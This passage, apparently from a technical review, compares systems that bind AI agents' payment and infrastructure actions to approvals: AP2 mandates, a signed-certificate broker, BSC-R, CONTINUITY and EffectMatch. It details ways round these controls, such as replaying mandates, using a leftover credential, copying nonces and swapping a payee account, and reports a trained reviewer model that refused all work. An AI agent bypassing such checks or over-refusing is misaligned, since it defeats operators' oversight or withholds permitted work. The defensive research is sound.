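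The same thing can happen without a missed match. After a timeout, the agent may ask the manager for approval again, and the manager may assume the first attempt failed and approve the payment a second time. CapLease treats retries of one confirmation request as one decision, but a new request creates a new approval. The approval screen should therefore show that the result of an earlier payment for INV-17 is unknown.

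Telling the agent why the system refused also helps. In 100 tasks under attack, clear refusal messages raised the number completed safely from 9 to 37, and prompting the agent to replan using the reason raised it to 55.

Xu and colleagues also built Server Ledger, a second design that keeps the same records but gives the executor only a reference to look up. It prevented the same failures, so the protection came from the shared record, not from sending a signed token. The record contains version numbers for the policy and the tool's definition, but neither design compares the account balance with its value at approval. An approval could still be unspent after the balance has fallen to 300, so both a durable record and checks on the invoice's state are needed.

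### AP2's mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, shows how these problems arise when several companies handle one purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed permissions called mandates, including one for the purchase, which goes to the merchant, and one for the payment, which goes to the company that supplies the payment credential. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout. The payment mandate also specifies the payee, amount, currency and payment method.

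If the user is present, they approve a closed mandate for one exact purchase. Otherwise they sign an open mandate with limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, and the agent later signs a closed mandate within those limits. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so someone who steals only the mandate can't use it.

The merchant compares the checkout hash with its latest version of the checkout. This partly protects against drift, because a merchant that issues a new checkout with a higher price will reject a mandate for the old one. The mandates contain no account balance, so the issuer of the card or other payment method is responsible for checking for sufficient funds.

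*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, from February 2026, examined the original version. The researchers pointed out that AP2 didn't require verifiers to refuse a mandate they had already accepted. They described four threats:

- An agent or attacker submits the same mandate again while it is still valid.
- Someone redirects a mandate to a different merchant or task.
- Leaked details help someone misuse a mandate.
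- Someone copies a mandate from debugging logs and replays it.

In one simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. Tracking nonces stopped only repeats, and checking the merchant and task stopped only redirection. Using both stopped all the attacks. These results follow almost directly from the rules being tested, but they show that neither check can replace the other.

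AP2 version 0.2, released in April 2026, largely solves the redirection problem by binding both mandates to the merchant's signed checkout. Its protection against repeated use is weaker. An agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This is the right rule when a reply is lost, because a timeout doesn't show that the attempt was rejected. But if the receipt never arrives, the agent has to stop, and AP2 leaves receipt retrieval outside its scope.

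The rule also works only if the agent follows it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker, yet makes the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, responsible for not signing overlapping mandates. That may be a mistake, since another passage suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before it is signed. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

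If an agent uses one open mandate to buy the same shoes from two merchants, neither merchant can detect the duplicate alone, because each sees a valid mandate for the first time. A payment company that handles both purchases could notice, and AP2 requires tracking of past payments when a mandate sets a total budget or allows recurring use. But an open mandate can allow several payment methods, and if different companies handle the two payments, neither would see both unless they shared records.

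Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 in August and still listed replay among its threats. They identified 48 threats in total and put nine in a group they call state-binding failures. Besides replay, these include:

- changing the cart after the user has reviewed it but before anyone signs
- races at a tool server that the shopper's and the merchant's agents share, which leave the two sides with different versions of the transaction
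- using an old receipt to settle an authorization that has since expired
- altering unsigned risk data that payment companies may use to decide whether to ask for further checks

Aviv and colleagues scored replay at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents could use the same mandate at once, both in the medium band, which ends at 6.9. The scores assume no protection beyond the protocol and depend partly on judgement. The team built working attacks for the eight threats they rated high, which include the unsigned risk data but not replay. Their work suggests that replay is possible under version 0.2, but it doesn't show that any real deployment is vulnerable. They found no complete public deployment to test.

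### Expiry

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or forgotten token is useful, but it doesn't detect drift, and some tasks can't use short lifetimes. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample open mandate lasts an hour. But a user who asks an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100 may have to leave the mandate open for weeks. In that time they may change their mind or buy the shoes elsewhere, so they need a way to cancel it. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage active mandates. Cancelling through the agent doesn't help much if an attacker controls it, unless the companies that verify the mandate also learn of the cancellation.

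Nonces don't solve this problem either, because the manager may have cancelled a token before anyone used it. *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), a draft internet specification, distinguishes protection against replay from evidence that an authorization is still current.

### Revocation and epochs

The validator can cancel one token by adding its identifier to a list that executors check. If someone discovers that a faulty policy has approved hundreds of payments, it is faster to use an epoch, a counter whose value the validator puts in every token. If the current epoch is 7, the company advances it to 8, and executors refuse any token that still contains 7.

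Raising the epoch cancels good approvals along with bad ones. Separate epochs for each agent, vendor or policy would cancel fewer good approvals, but executors would have more counters to check. An executor should never accept an epoch lower than one it has already seen, because restoring an old backup could otherwise make cancelled tokens valid again.

The signature on an old token stays valid after the epoch changes, so the cancellation works only once the executor knows the new value. If a token has $L$ seconds left and the executor learns of the change after $d$ seconds, the executor can keep accepting the token for up to

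$$\min(L, d)$$

With five-minute tokens and executors that fetch the epoch every 30 seconds, a token can keep working for about 30 seconds after it is cancelled, plus any network delay. With 30-second tokens and a fetch every minute, a cancelled token can, in the worst case, work until it expires, just as it would without an epoch.

An executor that loses its connection may not learn of the change until the token expires. It should refuse payments once its copy of the epoch is older than a set limit. This caps the delay, but a network failure will then also block legitimate payments.

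The executor can remove the delay by reading the epoch from the main database and locking that row until the payment commits. Anyone advancing the epoch must then wait for payments in progress to finish, and the executor uses the new value for every payment that starts afterwards. This requires the validator's epoch and the payment record to be in the same database, or in databases that can commit together.

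CapLease similarly uses one ledger to decide whether a cancellation or an executor's claim came first. Xu and colleagues found no violations in 28,200 races between cancellations and claims, half run on CapLease and half on Server Ledger. If the cancellation comes first, execution can't begin. If the claim comes first, recovery continues with the existing key, even if the executor crashes and restarts an hour later. For the invoice, the company might want the stricter rule of checking again for a cancellation before any retry, since the bank may not have received the first request.

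## What complete systems stop, cost and miss

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a program that combines a signed approval, a state check, a nonce, an epoch and short-lived credentials. Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io published the paper in June 2026 and ran a prototype of about 4,200 lines against live Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Kubernetes systems. Their project's earlier design, *OpenKedge* (2026), limited each approval to an action, a set of resources and a period of time. The broker's certificate also contains the evidence behind the approval.

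### One firewall change

Suppose an agent proposes opening port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. An admission service acts as the validator. It checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate containing:

- the contract, which consists of the operation, its target, the exact parameters, any further limits and a risk level
- the evidence the admission service relied on
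- the period during which the certificate is valid
- the policy version and the revocation epoch
- a nonce, an identifier and the name of the issuer

The agent's software sends the request and the certificate to the broker, which makes eight checks:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The request has the certificate's identifier and nonce, and its operation, target and parameters fit the contract.
3. The certificate is within its validity period.
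4. The policy version is current.
5. The revocation epoch is current.
6. The live state has not drifted too far from the evidence.
7. Nobody has used the nonce.
8. The cloud platform, or a proxy that the broker controls, can enforce every limit in the contract.

The eighth check exists because cloud permissions are often too coarse. AWS can restrict a credential to adding inbound rules to one security group (a set of firewall rules), but it may not be able to restrict it to port 443. The broker's proxy therefore compares the port and addresses in the outgoing request with those in the contract. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses.

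The broker then reserves the nonce in its database, together with the certificate's identifier. The nonce stays used even if the call fails, unless the broker can prove after a crash that the call never went out. The broker obtains a credential for the job only after reserving the nonce. According to the paper, the credential lasts 900 seconds on AWS and 60 seconds on Kubernetes, and the agent never receives it.

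Every request leaves a signed record. If a check fails, the record includes the failed check and the reason. If the broker attempts the change, the record includes the start and end times, the result and, where available, a hash of the state afterwards. The signatures reveal altered records but not deleted ones, so the design relies on the database to keep every record.

### What the broker adds to each call

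For each set-up, He and Yu timed 5,000 calls, one at a time. The 99th percentile is the time that 99% of calls did not exceed.

| Time in milliseconds | Kubernetes, median | Kubernetes, 99th percentile | AWS, median | AWS, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 12.5 | 19.8 | 85.0 | 112.5 |
| Added by the broker | 28.2 | 47.1 | 136.9 | 284.1 |
| Estimated total | 40.7 | 66.9 | 221.9 | 396.6 |

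The totals are sums of the first two rows, not separate measurements. Adding the two 99th percentiles probably overstates the 99th percentile of the total delay, because both delays are unlikely to peak on the same call.

Cryptography accounts for almost none of the added time. Checking the signature, parsing the certificate and matching the contract together took less than 0.3 milliseconds. On AWS, reading the live state took 85.3 milliseconds and obtaining the credential took 46.7 milliseconds, together 96% of the total. On Kubernetes, each of these two steps took 12.1 milliseconds. Reserving the nonce took 3.2 milliseconds on both platforms.

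The paper's text gives AWS figures of 105.2 milliseconds for the credential and 195 for the whole broker, which differ from those in its tables. Replacing the table's credential figure of 46.7 with 105.2 brings the total to 195.4, so the figures in the text are probably left over from an earlier measurement.

These delays hardly matter for a firewall change. Throughput could be a tighter limit, since it peaked at 820 requests per second on Kubernetes and 240 on AWS, where the credential service began rejecting requests.

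The order of the steps also leaves a commit gap. After reading the live state, the broker still has to obtain a credential, and someone could change the firewall during those 46.7 milliseconds or while the call is running. The paper describes no condition on the final call that would catch such a change. On Kubernetes, the broker could close the gap by sending the `resourceVersion` it had checked along with the update.

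With drift tolerance set to zero, the broker refused every request whose target had changed. These made up 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Some of the refusals were probably unnecessary, because the changes included edits to a security group's description or tags.

He and Yu also injected nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each:

- a change with no valid certificate
- a request that didn't match its certificate
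- a reused nonce
- an outdated policy version
- an outdated revocation epoch
- a malformed certificate
- a subnet that had changed since approval
- a forbidden parameter
- a lost connection to the revocation service

The broker refused all 9,000. It has a specific check for each of these faults, so the result shows that the checks work, but not how the broker would handle an attacker looking for faults the checks don't cover.

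### What a cancellation leaves open

The broker fetches the current epoch from the revocation service every five seconds and uses the stored value between fetches. When He and Yu advanced the epoch, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start rejecting old certificates. At its top AWS rate, the broker could make about 1,250 changes in 5.2 seconds if that many cancelled approvals were waiting.

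If the broker loses its connection to the revocation service, the stored epoch expires after five seconds and the broker then refuses all requests. The 100% refusal rate in the fault test seems to count only requests made after the epoch expires. An attacker who cuts the connection just before a cancellation could therefore keep using the old epoch for up to five seconds.

The AWS credential leaves a much longer gap. It lasts 15 minutes, the shortest lifetime AWS allows, according to the paper. The broker checks the epoch and the nonce before it obtains the credential, but AWS checks neither when someone uses it. If the broker obtains a credential at 12:04 and the company advances the epoch at 12:05, anyone who has copied the credential can still use it until 12:19.

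The copied credential works only for adding inbound rules to one security group. A thief could still use it to open port 22, commonly used for remote logins, as well as port 443. The proxy would catch the wrong port, but only if AWS refuses requests that bypass the proxy. The company has to set up that restriction separately, for example by accepting requests only from a particular network endpoint.

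He and Yu's 60-second Kubernetes tokens are doubtful. Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* gives a minimum lifetime of 600 seconds for tokens that Kubernetes supplies to running programs. *Kubernetes service account tokens*, a guide on a personal website, gives the same minimum for TokenRequest, the interface the broker uses. A request for a 60-second token should therefore fail on a standard cluster, and He and Yu don't explain how theirs succeeded.

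If the real minimum is ten minutes, a stolen Kubernetes token is nearly as useful as a stolen AWS credential. The broker could shorten that time by tying the token to another object, such as a Secret (stored confidential data), and deleting the object after the call. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, deleting the Secret revokes the token, and if the deletion is still pending, the token stops working 60 seconds after the deletion time.

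### Any other credential defeats the broker

Suppose a developer left an AWS key in the agent's settings for debugging. The agent can use that key to send the firewall change directly to AWS. The key is valid and has the right permission, so AWS opens the port. Nobody checks a certificate, a nonce or the live state, because only the broker runs those checks.

The paper's security proof excludes this case by assuming that agents hold no credentials that can change production systems, and that those systems accept changes only from the broker and the sessions it creates. The company has to make both assumptions true.

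On AWS, the paper recommends organization-wide rules that deny risky actions to everyone else. On Kubernetes, it recommends removing write permissions from the agents' accounts and adding a webhook, a program that Kubernetes calls before accepting a change. The webhook rejects changes that don't include a certificate identifier and nonce from the broker's records.

The webhook is a weak second barrier if the permissions are wrong. Anyone who can read the object can see the identifier and nonce in its annotations, and an agent with write access might copy them onto a different change. Comparing the change with the certificate would prevent that, but the description of the webhook doesn't include such a comparison.

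The first threat the paper lists is bypassing the broker, but none of the nine injected faults tests a direct call to AWS or Kubernetes with another credential. A company adopting the design should run that test itself, using every credential it can find in the agent's environment.

An agent may also reach the same effect by another route. Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *CONTINUITY* that an agent could send the same confidential data by email, through a browser, with a shell command or through another agent. They argue that companies should protect kinds of effect rather than named tools. Their CONTINUITY system passes signed security information from one component to the next. When they turned off the requirement that every route go through a protected executor but kept all the other checks, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting they tested.

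### BSC-R binds the action and the authority together

A system called BSC-R, which Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, introduced in September, puts its last check at the point where an effect becomes durable. When a call is ready for approval, BSC-R computes an authentication code:

$$\tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(\mathrm{canon}(a) \,\|\, \mathrm{canon}(\pi(z)) \,\|\, n\big)$$

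Here $a$ is the action, $z$ is the authorization state at approval, $\pi$ selects the relevant fields, $\mathrm{canon}$ is canonicalization, $n$ is a nonce and $k$ is a secret key.

Just before the call takes effect, the executor recomputes the code from the actual call and the current state. It also checks some conditions directly, such as whether someone has revoked the permission. If the code matches and the conditions hold, it uses up the nonce and carries out the call in one atomic step.

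The selected fields describe authority rather than the invoice:

- the person the agent acts for, and the agent itself
- the agent's authority and the scope delegated to it
- the policy's identity, digest and epoch
- a marker for data from untrusted sources

A withdrawn permission would stop the payment for INV-17, but a balance that fell from 900 to 300 would stop it only if an operator had added the balance to the fields.

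An earlier version of BSC-R also compared the authorization record's internal identifier, which made it refuse valid calls. The software that produces these records can recreate one with the same rights but a new identifier. For example, an agent's permission might change from record 811 to record 812 with the same limits under the same policy, and BSC-R would treat that as a change in authority. Shu dropped the identifier and kept the fields that define the rights. Dropping too many fields would be worse, because a permission with different rights could then pass as the original.

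Shu tested BSC-R against drift on 10,302 tool calls that agents had proposed in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. In most cases, a separate program made a change after the call was approved. BSC-R then decided whether to carry out each call. The changes made 4,403 calls invalid, and the other 5,899 remained valid.

| What the check covered | Invalid calls carried out | Valid calls carried out |
|---|---|---|
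| An early check only | 4,403 (100%) | 5,899 |
| The action only | 2,665 (60.5%) | 5,899 |
| The state only | 1,719 (39.0%) | 5,899 |
| Both | 0 | 5,899 |

The early check was certain to fail because every change came after it. The 60.5% and 39.0% depend on the mix of changes in the test. Judging from the totals, only about 19 of the invalid cases seem to have involved a change that either check alone would have caught. With more altered actions and fewer altered permissions, binding the action would have done better and binding the state would have done worse.

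The valid calls provide better evidence. Only 1,631 cases had no change, so at least 4,268 valid calls went through despite a change. BSC-R can therefore ignore some irrelevant changes. But Shu designed both the system and the changes, and withdrew the first version of this test because it was circular. In the new version, the program that makes the changes doesn't read the verifier's results.

Computing and checking the code took a median of 0.087 milliseconds. In a later test that also kept a durable record of used authorizations, the median was 21.1 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 62.2. The two tests followed different paths through the software, so the difference isn't a precise measure of the time storage adds.

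### Attacks that a matching token doesn't stop

Shu also ran BSC-R's final check on 2,847 AgentDojo episodes in which an attacker plants text to make the agent do something harmful. The check did not change the outcome of any episode. With or without it, attacks succeeded in 1.6% of episodes and agents completed 80.6% of their tasks.

The planted text misleads the agent before the agent proposes a call. Nothing in this set-up checked whether the call was a good idea, and the call didn't change after approval, so the final check allowed it.

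Judging the calls reduces these attacks but also blocks useful work. A stricter set of rules lowered attack success to 0.1% and task completion to 69.4%. Shu also trained a model to decide which calls to allow. In all twelve training runs it learned to refuse everything, so no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 35.1% of their tasks.

A second limit showed up in a test suite that Zheng and Yang had written for CONTINUITY, where BSC-R let through 640 of 2,560 attacks, or 25%. The attacks cover 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations each, and the suite inserts them directly, without a language model. BSC-R completed all 700 of the suite's harmless tasks and held back all 200 ambiguous ones.

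BSC-R handled all 1,360 attacks that broke rules its checks covered, including 160 replays and repeated requests. More than half of the other 1,200 attacks succeeded. These broke rules the checks did not cover, such as rules about where data came from, which component may sign at which stage, and whether a component had translated a call correctly.

In Zheng and Yang's example of a bad translation, a gateway approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`, and a faulty or hostile adapter then replaces the alias with the attacker's bank account number. If the system computes its token after this step, the token covers the attacker's account, and every later comparison matches. To prevent this, CONTINUITY requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to the account the adapter inserted.

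In their own tests, 65.6% of attacks succeeded against a policy check combined with a token bound to the final action, because nothing connected the approved call to the final one. This is another reason for the validator to resolve names such as V-3 before it computes the payload hash.

CONTINUITY stopped all 2,560 attacks. Its designers also wrote the attacks, and they warn against reading the result as a real-world failure rate. The suite was not a completely fresh test for BSC-R, because an earlier run on outside scenarios had led Shu to remove the internal identifier. Shu did settle the new rules before the final run.

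### Comparing the result with the approval

A call can match its token, meet every condition and still change more than anyone approved. For example, when a call sets an invoice's status to "paid", a database trigger (code that runs automatically after certain changes) may also insert a notification. Neither the payload hash nor the state hash would reveal this, because the notification doesn't exist until the call runs.

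EffectMatch, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, published in September, compares the lasting result with the approved one. With a database, it works as follows:

1. Before execution, the application lists the lasting changes it will accept, such as one invoice going from "pending" to "paid".
2. EffectMatch ties this list to the current state and to a single execution, and marks the approval as used.
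3. It confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could have a lasting effect.
4. It runs the operation in a transaction and leaves the transaction open. Recording code logs every write, including those that triggers cause.
5. It compares the logged changes with the approved list. If they are the same, it repeats its checks and commits. If not, it cancels the transaction.
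6. It saves the verdict, which later tasks must read before they start.

EffectMatch also does not commit if it can't establish that it has detected every change. It keeps every table it monitors locked until the transaction ends, which meant 11 to 13 tables in the team's main database tests.

The team tested three database tasks with hidden faults that added a write, removed a row or altered a value. Ordinary transactions committed all 27 wrong results, and so did AgentSpec, a rule system that checked each database command before it ran. But AgentSpec had blocked all nine unapproved writes that were visible in a command. EffectMatch rejected all 27 wrong results and committed the nine correct ones. On twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, it rejected all 117 wrong results and committed all 36 from runs without a fault.

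Comparing results also avoids some needless rejections. In 36 of the runs on these twelve tasks, the test repeated a call, and in 27 of them the final state matched the approved one. EffectMatch committed those 27 and rejected the other nine. A simpler system that discarded the work after any tool error accepted all nine wrong results and rejected twelve correct ones.

A tool call needs a valid approval even if its result is correct. When the team turned off the check on who supplied the approved list, EffectMatch accepted lists from an untrusted source in all 20 trials. When they turned off the single-use rule, all 20 replays caused a second effect.

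Reviewing a call before it runs can't replace checking its result. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 38 pairs of operations. One operation in each pair had a hidden effect and the other did not, but their descriptions beforehand were identical. The model allowed both operations in eight pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it missed eight hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless operations. No reviewer with the same information could have told the two operations in a pair apart, but observing the results distinguished them in all 38 pairs.

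EffectMatch added about 1.1 milliseconds to typical business tasks. Checking every route to a lasting effect added more, raising the time for one database operation from 13.3 to 29.1 milliseconds. In 108 runs with live agents, every agent reached the approved result. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the software did not save that result until the team fixed how a run ends and tried again.

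Producing the approved list is the main practical obstacle, because someone has to know the full correct result before the operation runs. The researchers hand-wrote the rules for deriving that result for three of the 21 database tasks in their collection. The others need set-up steps or features that the prototype lacks. In one task, the detailed instructions implied nine employees but the last sentence gave the number as ten, so the researchers had to decide which was right.

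A larger comparison on 206 tasks used the result of an earlier fault-free run as the approved result. EffectMatch committed all 618 clean runs and none of the 492 wrong results. A company paying a new invoice usually has no such earlier run to copy from.

Outside systems limit what EffectMatch can do about a wrong result. On GitHub, it read back five fields of an issue after each change and held later tasks when a field was wrong, but it couldn't undo the change. If the bank took an unapproved fee while paying INV-17, EffectMatch could only stop the next task, and only after the fee appeared in the bank's records.

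### Trusted parts and outside tests

Each system relies on some parts that an attacker must not control, and almost all the testing comes from the systems' own designers.

| System | Parts that must be trustworthy | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Execution Broker | Broker, signing keys, revocation service, database, the cloud's permission system | Apparently none published |
| BSC-R | Executor, secret key, canonicalization code, record of used nonces, sources of current state | None reported, though others wrote the CONTINUITY suite |
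| EffectMatch | Approving application, runtime and its keys, policy store, software that observes changes | None reported, though some tasks came from public collections |
| CONTINUITY | Issuers of permissions and statements, verifier, key service, executors | Shu ran it on the same suite |

The Sovereign Execution Broker can obtain every credential the agents need, so an attacker who controls it needs no certificate. If it stops working, no agent can change anything, and people have to use emergency accounts that the agents must not be able to access.

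A trusted part can also be wrong without being compromised. If the admission service approves a harmful firewall rule, the broker will carry it out. If CONTINUITY's directory lists the wrong account for a merchant, the money will go to that account even though every signature is valid.

Shu's run of CONTINUITY comes closest to a replication. As in the original, no attack succeeded and all 700 harmless tasks were completed. Because the run used the designers' own tests, it confirms that the result is repeatable but doesn't show whether the system would resist other attacks. Shu and Yu say they will release the broker's code, which others would need to repeat their measurements. The other three systems date from September 2026, so others have had little time to test them.
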